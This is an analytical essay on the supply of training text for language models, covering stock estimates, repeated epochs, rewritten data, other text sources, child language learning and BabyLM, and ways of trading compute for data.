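Epoch AI's median estimate is that a training run will use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. This assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla paper's recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Many use more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text needs less computation to run. At five times the recommended ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at 100 times, only until 2025. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version used about ten times the recommended ratio.

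Epoch AI's page still gave these dates in May 2026. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about an eighth of the effective stock of 300 trillion. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest language data sets were doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a data set of Qwen3's size in 2025 would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2029.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress at once. Developers could keep training larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as using up to 100 times more computing power in the usual way. After that, the gains would level off.

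### Why the totals differ

In a 2022 post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, the blogger nostalgebraist counted about 3.2 trillion tokens of text. In 2024, Educating Silicon added up the world's text source by source and got 100 to 200 trillion tokens of good public text, or about 2,000 trillion including private messages and email. The table converts all the estimates to tokens.

| Estimate | Tokens | What it counts |
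|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, 2022 | 3.2 trillion | Text of the kind developers already used |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022, high quality | 12 trillion | Books, papers, news, code and filtered web pages |
| Educating Silicon, public | 100 to 200 trillion | Good public text in all languages |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024, effective | 300 trillion | The best indexed pages, each used several times |
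| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024, raw | 510 trillion | Every indexed page, used once |
| Educating Silicon, with private text | 2,000 trillion | Also messages, email and social media |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022, full range | 93 to 93,000 trillion | From one web archive to recorded speech |

The estimates differ mostly because people chose to count different things. The lowest, 3.2 trillion, is close to the 4 trillion English tokens left in FineWeb once all near-duplicates are removed. The highest comes mainly from a model of recorded speech, one of two models that the researchers called "highly theoretical" and trusted least.

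Two quite different methods give similar estimates of how much good web text there is. Keeping 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens leaves 51 to 204 trillion. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that all high-quality web text comes to 60 to 160 trillion tokens, though it calls its reasoning "extremely crude".

FineWeb suggests a lower total than Epoch AI's estimate. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, so FineWeb's 4 trillion distinct English tokens imply about 9 trillion in all languages. Google's index has roughly four times as many pages as Common Crawl, which would bring the total to 36 trillion. Repeating that text in training would make it equivalent to 110 to 180 trillion tokens, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. This calculation assumes that the text is strictly deduplicated, which made FineWeb worse, and that pages missing from Common Crawl are as good as those in it.

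### Training on the same text again

Repetition accounts for most of the effective stock. Without it, the 300 trillion tokens would be 60 to 100 trillion.

The evidence for it comes mainly from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model trained on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. They then fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

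D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e<sup>−R/R*</sup>)

- D′ is the effective data.
- U is the number of distinct tokens.
- R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs.
- R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fitted value is about 15.

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion good tokens and trains for four epochs. R is 3, so the part in brackets is 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 0.181. The effective data is 100 + 100 × 15 × 0.181, or 372 trillion tokens. The model processes 400 trillion tokens, so the effective data is only 7% less than it would be if none were repeated.

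| Epochs | What 100 trillion distinct tokens are worth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 197 trillion |
| 4 | 372 trillion |
| 8 | 659 trillion |
| 16 | 1,050 trillion |
| 40 | 1,490 trillion |
| No limit | 1,600 trillion |

The later rows are too optimistic, because in the formula extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, whereas in the experiments the loss eventually rose. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and expected that better regularisation (methods that keep a model from memorising its training text) could prevent it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same rise in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens.

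*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the size of the model and the number of times the data is repeated. In its experiments, strong weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero, reduced the damage from repetition by about 70%. The number of times developers can usefully repeat data therefore depends partly on their training settings.

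Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without fitting a formula first. They trained each size of model on different amounts of new text, then checked how much new text gave the same loss as a repeated run. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of the repeats then fell to one half at about

2.7 × (D/N)<sup>0.24</sup> epochs

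where D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. That comes to about five epochs for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and ten for one trained on 300.

At the half-value point, five epochs are worth three times the distinct text, and ten are worth 5.5 times. The 2023 formula gives 4.5 and 7.8 times. The newer results therefore fit Epoch AI's factor of three to five quite well but give little reason to expect a factor of 16. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the loss was higher than after a single epoch on the same text.

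When the amount of distinct text stayed fixed, larger models also reached their lowest loss after fewer epochs. A model with 127 million parameters did so after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after about four. When the text grew along with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed.

The half-value formula gives a fairly encouraging result for the largest models. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained for four epochs on 100 trillion tokens would process 80 tokens per parameter, which puts the half-value point at about eight epochs. But the formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, so this estimate extrapolates to a model more than 10,000 times larger.

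Since repeating text does little harm at first, a developer may do better to repeat good pages than to add poor ones. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) notes that in one of Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, two passes over the better half of a data set gave better results than one pass over all of it. The post suggests that 50 trillion selected tokens used five times might beat 250 trillion used once.

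### Text that models rewrite

Models can produce as much text as developers want. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 49 trillion tokens a year. Villalobos and colleagues consider such text most promising for training where a program can check it, as in mathematics and code. For ordinary prose, they worry that repeatedly training on model output would make the text more uniform and less realistic.

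Most recent work therefore has a model rewrite human text instead of inventing its own. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training only on rewritten web pages was no faster than training on the original pages, and training only on textbooks a model wrote from scratch was worse. In the longer training runs, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone.

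A developer who already has good filters may not see the same gain. Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered Common Crawl, so some of the improvement probably came from cleaning up bad pages. Larger models also benefited less from a high share of rewritten text.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rewritten text with a harder baseline, the filtered web pages from DataComp-LM. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of which were rewritten text. Only one of eight older rewriting instructions gave clearly better results than the web pages.

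| Training text | Average score on 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 13.8 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Rewritten as questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Rewritten as a table with a question | 14.8 |
| Rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |

The tests include mathematics problems and questions about tables, so some of the improvement may come from practising the format. Making the rewriting model larger than 1 billion parameters didn't reliably help, so the rewriting can be done with less computation. Niklaus and colleagues released 486 billion tokens of rewritten text and report that Su and colleagues had already made 2 trillion for Nemotron-CC.

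These experiments measure the quality of rewritten text more than how far it makes a small supply go. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) directly tested how far rewriting stretches a small supply by giving models 5% to 15% of the text that Chinchilla recommends. A model with about a billion parameters rewrote each page in new words or turned it into an exercise, such as a question with an answer. Training rewarded this model for writing well, keeping to the source and producing text that the student model hadn't yet learned to predict.

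The next table shows how much new text would have given the same average score on nine tests.

| Student model | Human text | Value when repeated | Value when also rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.4 billion tokens | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
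| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

Yu and Xiong summarise the gain from rewriting as 3.4 to 5.2 times the value of repetition, although the third row shows 8.6 times. Rewriting made the text worth 18 to 56 times as much as the original human text.

There is good reason to doubt that the whole web could be stretched this far. In the third row, the student processed 61.2 billion tokens and scored as well as if it had trained on 67.6 billion new ones. This is possible because the comparison uses test scores, and the rewritten text probably suits the tests better than web pages do. The reward for useful text also relied on a collection of instructions and exercises, so it would favour text that resembles them.

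The rewriting model had also trained on far more text than the student. Yu and Xiong tried to keep it from adding outside knowledge, and a second model judged 96% of the exercises faithful to their sources. But choosing good wording and sensible questions also takes knowledge that the student's few billion tokens may not contain. A developer who had already used all the text in the world would have no model trained on more text to do the rewriting.

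### Speech, scans and private messages

The rest of the supply is text that web archives mostly miss. Educating Silicon estimates how much each source could provide.

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Speech on YouTube | 7 trillion |
| Speech on TikTok | 4.9 trillion |
| Podcasts, radio and television archives | 1.4 trillion |
| Every published book | 21 trillion |
| Academic papers and patents | 1.2 trillion |
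| US federal court documents | 2.7 trillion |
| Facebook posts | 140 trillion |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion |
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion |

The YouTube figure is based on 14.7 billion public videos averaging about ten minutes each. The blog assumes that a quarter of them contain useful speech, at 140 words a minute. All the recorded speech in the table totals about 13 trillion tokens, so transcribing it would add a smaller amount of good text than Common Crawl contains.

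The images in video might provide more training data than the speech. Villalobos and colleagues count each second of video as 30 tokens and put the world's video on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, although their inputs multiply to about 4,000 trillion. The figure of 30 is a compromise between one estimate of three tokens per image and the hundreds that image-reading programs use. Speech provides at most four or five tokens a second, so at least 25 of the 30 would have to come from the images. The researchers cite experiments in which training on text together with other kinds of data improved results on both, but a second of video may still teach a model much less about language than 30 tokens of text.

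Books are the largest public source that developers could scan. Google has scanned about 4.8 trillion tokens from 40 million of the roughly 180 million titles. Most academic papers are PDFs, many of which need text-recognition software, and many papers are behind paywalls. American court documents are public, but downloading them all at 10 cents a page would cost about $1 billion. Scanning and transcribing everything public in the table would add about 38 trillion tokens to the roughly 100 trillion of good web text. These estimates don't measure how useful the text is for training, and replacing web pages with books and papers lowered scores in the DataComp-LM experiments.

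Private text is a much larger supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the web could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They consider training on private messages a grave violation of privacy, and no single company has access to all of them. Meta reportedly used no user data to train Llama 3.

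### Comparing the requirement with the supply

A requirement of 1,000 to 10,000 times the original training set comes to 300 to 3,000 trillion tokens for GPT-3 and 36,000 to 360,000 trillion for Qwen3. Qwen3 stands in here for a 2026 model because no developer has documented a larger training set. The Qwen3 figures are for reaching a much lower loss.

The next table compares them with the central estimates of the supply. It assumes that filtering keeps 20% of the web.

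| Text required | Raw web (510 trillion) | Filtered (100 trillion) | Filtered and repeated (300 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × GPT-3 | Fits | 3 times too much | Just fits |
| 10,000 × GPT-3 | 6 times too much | 30 times too much | 10 times too much |
| 1,000 × Qwen3 | 70 times too much | 360 times too much | 120 times too much |
| 10,000 × Qwen3 | 700 times too much | 3,600 times too much | 1,200 times too much |

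The usable text amounts to at most 1,000 times GPT-3's text, and only if it includes all the languages on the web. If 45% of the good text is English, the effective English stock is about 135 trillion tokens, less than half of what 1,000 times GPT-3's text would require. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, all languages together would supply only a third of that requirement.

According to the fitted scaling laws, GPT-3 would need 500 to 3,700 times its training data, or 150 to 1,100 trillion tokens. There is enough text for the lower half of that range, but the top is slightly above Epoch AI's highest estimate of the text available.

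Developers would need more than ordinary repetition to reach 10,000 times GPT-3's text. The 2023 formula gives 3,200 trillion tokens if 40% of the web is good enough and developers repeat it without limit, but the later experiments suggest that repeating text so many times would harm the models. Rewriting could make 100 trillion tokens as useful as 1,800 to 5,600 trillion if Yu and Xiong's results held for 25,000 times more text than they tested.

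Computing power would also be a problem. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* estimates that training on 100 trillion tokens 20 times would take about 15 million of Nvidia's B200 chips six months and cost around $800 billion. By the 2023 formula, those 2,000 trillion processed tokens would be only as useful as about 1,200 trillion new ones.

No combination of sources comes close to 1,000 times Qwen3's text, or 36,000 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon estimates that people produce about 150 trillion tokens a day in speech and writing. Recording all of it would yield 36,000 trillion tokens in eight months and 360,000 trillion in more than six years.

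Training on the whole effective stock instead of Qwen3's text would roughly halve the data term, dividing it by 1.8 with the original Chinchilla exponent or by 2.2 with the refitted one.

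## Whether better training can replace more text

The requirements above assume that models will keep learning from text at today's rate. Researchers have reached the same loss with a quarter to a thirteenth as much text by repeating the text many times and combining several models. They have shown this only with small amounts of text, and the methods need a lot of computing power. That reduction is about one order of magnitude, while the input gap for recent models is about five.

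Better training could change the learning curve in two ways. It could shift the curve, so that a model reaches any given loss with, say, a fifth of the text. A model that would have needed 1,000 times GPT-3's text would then need 200 times. Or it could make the curve steeper by raising the data exponent, which saves more text the lower the target loss is. If the exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.5, shrinking the data term tenfold would take 100 times as much text instead of 3,700 times.

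The main evidence that language models could learn as well from much less text is that people learn language from far fewer words. Whether developers can reproduce this efficiency depends on why people need so few.

### Simpler and better-ordered input

According to *Baby Scale*, a 2024 experiment by Feng and colleagues suggested that language models learn less from speech to children than from the mixture of speech, books, subtitles and encyclopedia articles used in the BabyLM contest. This is evidence against the idea that models would learn more per word from the short, repetitive sentences adults speak to toddlers than from web pages.

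*Baby Scale* went further by training models on transcripts of what individual children heard, taken from videos filmed from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking families. The next table gives a small GPT-2 model's scores on three tests where guessing scores 50%.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Properties of things | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average | 142,000 | 55% | 50% | 50% |
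| One family, largest | 726,000 | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67% | 51% | 50% |

The models learned some grammar but almost nothing about the world, partly because their 2.8 million tokens of training data amount to less than six months of speech for an average child. But models trained on up to 200 million words of family conversations invented by GPT-4 generally improved faster as the text grew. GPT-4 had learned from far more text than any child, so its conversations probably covered more of the world than talk at home does.

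Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families differed by several points in their scores, so the kind of speech may matter too. Of 175 features of the transcripts, the best predictors of a model's score included how varied the grammar was and how much the child and the caregiver each said. Several of these predictors are word counts, so they partly measure quantity again.

Changing the order of the text hasn't helped much either. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* cites experiments in which sorting the text by the child's age or by simplicity didn't improve models, and adds that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to the child's level. Many entrants in the first BabyLM contest ordered their text from easy to hard, and Warstadt and colleagues report that most gained nothing. These results are good evidence that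 simple input doesn't explain the gap for models of this kind, although a different kind of learner might benefit from it.

### Children learn faster as they go

The clearest measured difference between children and models is the shape of their learning curves. In the same work from August 2026, Frank describes the growth of a child's vocabulary with an exponent, κ. The odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to the amount of speech the child has heard, raised to the power κ.

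If one child in 1,000 says a word at age one, an exponent κ of 1 would mean that about two in 1,000 say it at age two, after hearing twice as much speech. An exponent of 10.6 would mean that about 600 in 1,000 do. The estimates for the study's five groups of children range from 10.6 to 13.3, while the exponents for GPT-2 models trained on speech to children cluster around 1.

Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory matures and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. The experiments on reordered text make a third possible cause, better-arranged input, less likely.

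Standard training includes nothing like a maturing memory. Large models seem to learn how to learn, since they can use an invented word correctly after one example in a prompt. But this ability, called in-context learning, usually appears only after training on far more text than a child hears. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, say that it has proved hard to produce in models trained on 100 million words or fewer. Producing it early might make the curve steeper instead of just shifting it, but this is speculation.

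The children's exponent may also overstate how much their learning speeds up. Parents reported which words their children said, so the exponent includes progress in speaking. A child who understood "spoon" for months before they could pronounce it would seem to have learned it suddenly.

### A million bits a second

The forum estimate that people take in 10<sup>15</sup> bits of experience, or a million bits a second for about 32 years, suggests that they aren't data-efficient at all. Language is a tiny part of that experience. The 145 million words that an average 20-year-old has heard and read would fill about 770 million bytes as plain text. That is about 6 billion bits, or 10<sup>10</sup> to the nearest power of ten.

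Counting the models' text the same way gives a surprising result.

| Source | Bits |
|---|---|
| A 20-year-old's words | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| GPT-3's training text | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Qwen3's training text | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Everything sensed in 32 years | 10<sup>15</sup> |

By this count, an adult has received about 100 times as much data as GPT-3 and about as much as Qwen3, so the input gap would disappear.

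One reply is that most of what people see is redundant, which weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Somebody who looks at the same room for an hour receives 3.6 billion bits, more than half as many as in all the words they meet by age 20, and learns very little. But even if only one visual bit in 1,000 were new, 10<sup>12</sup> bits would remain, over 100 times the language total. Text is also predictable, and Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter would make the language total roughly eight times smaller.

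A better reply is that people can learn language without much of this data. Blind children learn to talk, and deaf children whose parents sign learn a sign language. Blind children don't need thousands of times more words than sighted children, as they would if sight made up for a shortage of words that large. Helen Keller is a less clear example, because she saw and heard until she was about 19 months old and could still explore the world by touch and movement afterwards.

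These cases are better evidence about grammar than about common sense. Seeing and handling objects teaches people a lot about what falls and what breaks, but it doesn't teach them that "the author have books" is wrong. Models also learn grammar from much less text than they need for common sense. So experience of the physical world may explain much of why models need more text than people to learn common sense, even if it explains little of the gap for grammar.

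Adding pictures to training has not closed either gap so far. The BabyLM organisers offer a collection of 100 million words with 2.9 million images, and Gul and colleagues report that no entry in the image track beat the organisers' baseline models. This is a weak test of whether sensory experience helps with learning language. Half of the words are captions for pictures from the web, and the models couldn't handle objects. A three-year-old has been awake for about 47 million seconds, and has picked up familiar things, watched them move and seen them from many angles.

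### Genes and bigger brains

People might be born with knowledge that models have to learn, but the genome limits this knowledge to 750 million bytes. That is nearly the size, as plain text, of the 145 million words a person has encountered by age 20. Even if the entire genome stored text, it would only roughly double the language available to a person to learn from.

That rules out a large inherited store of facts, but people could still inherit a way of learning, because even a short learning rule can save an enormous amount of data. Models can also learn at least some of what linguists once thought required an inherited grammar without having one. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models trained on a human amount of text can learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people.

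Brains are also much bigger than the models in these experiments, and bigger models learn more from each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested how much increasing model size can help. Its main experiments used 200 million tokens of filtered web pages, or about 150 million words, almost exactly the middle estimate for a 20-year-old. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it memorised the text.

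With much stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew:

L = 0.05 / N<sup>1.02</sup> + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43, only 0.14 nats lower than the 3.57 reached by a model with 300 million parameters. The original Chinchilla formula gives about 3.7 for a brain-sized model trained on that much text, so tuning helps, but the loss is still far higher than GPT-3's 2.00. Losses from different data sets and tokenizers aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

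Size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain how people learn from so few words, at least judging by models of this design. A brain might use its extra connections differently than these models do.

### Talking back and choosing what to learn

Children can ask what something is and hear the answer, get corrected, and ignore whatever bores them. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a larger one. According to Gul and colleagues, no entry in that track beat the text-only models. This is weak evidence about interaction in general, because the track attracted so few entries that the organisers merged it into the others in 2026.

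Under the 2026 rules, the larger model may write text for the smaller one or score its answers, but everything it writes counts towards the word limit. It may not reveal the probabilities it gives to each word, because those would pass on knowledge from its own training without counting towards the limit.

Developers can also choose which text a model trains on. Selecting informative pages with D4 reduced the number of training steps by about 20%. This only partly imitates how a child learns, because D4 chooses from pages that already exist, while a child who asks why the moon is following the car gets an answer made for that question.

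### The BabyLM contests

The contests test all of these ideas together. The main track has a limit of 100 million words, and a smaller track has a limit of 10 million. The organisers compare the models on grammar, understanding and other skills.

| Year | Main change to the rules | Successful entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First contest, with any number of passes over the text | A model based on LTG-BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words |
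| 2024 | Improved text, and a set of images | GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one |
| 2025 | About ten passes at most | In the smaller track, a model that changes which words it hides as training goes on |
| 2026 | A track for English, Dutch and Chinese together | Results due at a workshop in late October |

Training a model to fill in hidden words seems to work well when text is limited. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track, which was trained this way. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the top two entries in a separate Chinese contest with 18 teams also came from the BERT family, though a GPT-style model came third.

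Warstadt and colleagues report that the best models in the 2023 contest, trained on 100 million words, beat Llama 2 overall on the contest's tests. Llama 2 had trained on about 15,000 times as many words.

But this does not mean the contest's methods make text 15,000 times more useful, because many of the tests measure grammar, which takes little text to learn. RoBERTa, an older model, came within 9 points of people on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 100 million words without any of the new methods. When a model is already close to the best possible score on a test, that test can't measure how much more text would help with harder tasks. Warstadt and colleagues also say that language models still do worse than people on many tests, despite training on much more text.

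The early winners could also be trained on the same text any number of times, an advantage that children lack. Without a limit on repeats, models trained with more computing power tended to score higher in 2024. The organisers thought it implausible that a child would hear every sentence hundreds of times, so they introduced the limit of about ten passes. Counting repeats, a model can now train on at most 1 billion words in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one.

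High scores also don't mean a model learns like a person. A 2023 entry found that models with better test scores were no better at predicting human reading data. The 2026 tests, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), therefore include comparisons with people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words.

### Spending computing power instead of text

Developers don't have to imitate how children learn. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3%. The paper therefore asks how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited.

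Their comparison was an ordinary model with the best number of passes and the best size. Its loss on 200 million tokens was 3.75. They then made three changes:

1. They increased weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual setting. This allowed larger models to keep improving, as described above.
2. They trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaged their predictions. This is called an ensemble. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.
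3. They made the models in the ensemble larger and estimated the loss for infinitely many infinitely large models, which came to 3.17.

An ordinary model would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the infinite ensemble's loss of 3.17. No one can train an infinite ensemble, but the best real one, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as an ordinary model would with 3.75 times as much text.

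Ensembles may help because each model happens to learn different patterns from the text. But they don't always beat a single large model. In a simplified mathematical setting, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that at large computing budgets, ensembles beat single models up to a certain width but lose to one 16 times wider.

Running eight models to answer every question would take much more computation than running one. The researchers avoided this with distillation, in which a student model learns from another model's output. They had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

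The saving stayed above fivefold when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for the three recipes had nearly the same data exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, and nearly the same irreducible loss. On this evidence, better training shifts the curve without making it steeper, so the saving should stay about the same with more text. But each curve was fitted using only four amounts of text, and most of the points are extrapolations. Llama 3's training set is more than 9,000 times the largest amount tested.

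Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, later improved on these methods by reducing the batch size, which is how much text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Developers usually choose large batches so that more chips can work at once. With 1 billion tokens of text, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.12 to 2.98. The model could also make 20 useful passes over the text instead of eight.

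Min then cut the documents into new sequences on every pass and applied weight decay to the numbers that represent each token. These changes, together with using the same numbers for input and output, lowered the loss to 2.95 and raised the number of useful passes to 32. On the curve from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the whole improvement would match the effect of roughly doubling the text, though the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

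Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when text repeats, because it has separate terms for model size and data, while the benefit of a bigger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

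The largest saving for a model trained from scratch comes from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They used 100 million tokens, about as many words as a 13-year-old has met, and models with 1.8 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 passes, did as well as Karpathy's nanochat program would with about ten times the text. Their own method raised this to 12.9 times:

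- The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and the program saves a copy of the model each time it reaches its lowest point. This produces many different models from one training run.
- After a few rounds, each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the copy before it.
- The program tests the copies on text kept out of training and gives the more useful ones more weight in the final prediction.

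On three multiple-choice tests, the saving was about 16 times. This is higher than the 5.17 above, probably in part because the earlier experiment compared against an ordinary model already tuned for repeated text.

### Adding up the savings

The next table converts the main results to orders of magnitude.

| Method | Saving in text | Orders of magnitude | Distinct text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay | 2.1 times | 0.3 | 200 million tokens |
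| Ensemble of five such models | 3.75 times | 0.6 | 200 million |
| Infinite ensemble, extrapolated | 5.2 times | 0.7 | 200 million |
| Mandal and colleagues' method | 12.9 times | 1.1 | 100 million |
| Rewritten text in long documents | 1.8 times | 0.3 | 200 million |
| Further training on mathematics | 17.5 times | 1.2 | 4 billion |

The last row has the largest figure but applies to a narrower task. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, an ensemble of models started from Llama 3.2, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text, and was then trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so the model trained on 73 billion tokens might also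 have done better with tuned settings.

The row on rewriting comes from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). Rewriting each page 32 times reduced the text needed by a factor of 1.48. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next reduced it by a factor of 1.8. An outside model, Llama 3.1, wrote the additions, so the saving relies on knowledge Llama gained from a much larger training set.

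Multiplying 12.9 by 1.8 and by the 1.3 from hiding tokens gives about 30, or one and a half orders of magnitude. The real total is probably lower, because several of the methods fix the same problem. Strong weight decay and small batches both keep a model from memorising repeated text, and Min found that tuning weight decay mattered much less once the batch size was right. Kim and colleagues found that training a model on its own output helped a single model but not an ensemble, whereas rewriting still helped an ensemble.

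Savings from filtering don't simply multiply with these either. Most of the experiments started from web pages that a strict filter had already selected.

Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion distinct tokens in the most data-efficient way could take more than 20 years, because small batches leave less work to divide among chips. Larger batches or faster parallel hardware would shorten this, but larger batches would also save less data.

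The ensemble that reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75 had seven parameters per token in each of its five models, while the Chinchilla rule calls for one parameter for every 20 tokens. Applying the same recipe to 100 trillion tokens, with about 16 passes, would take roughly 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> calculations, tens of thousands of times more than today's largest training runs.
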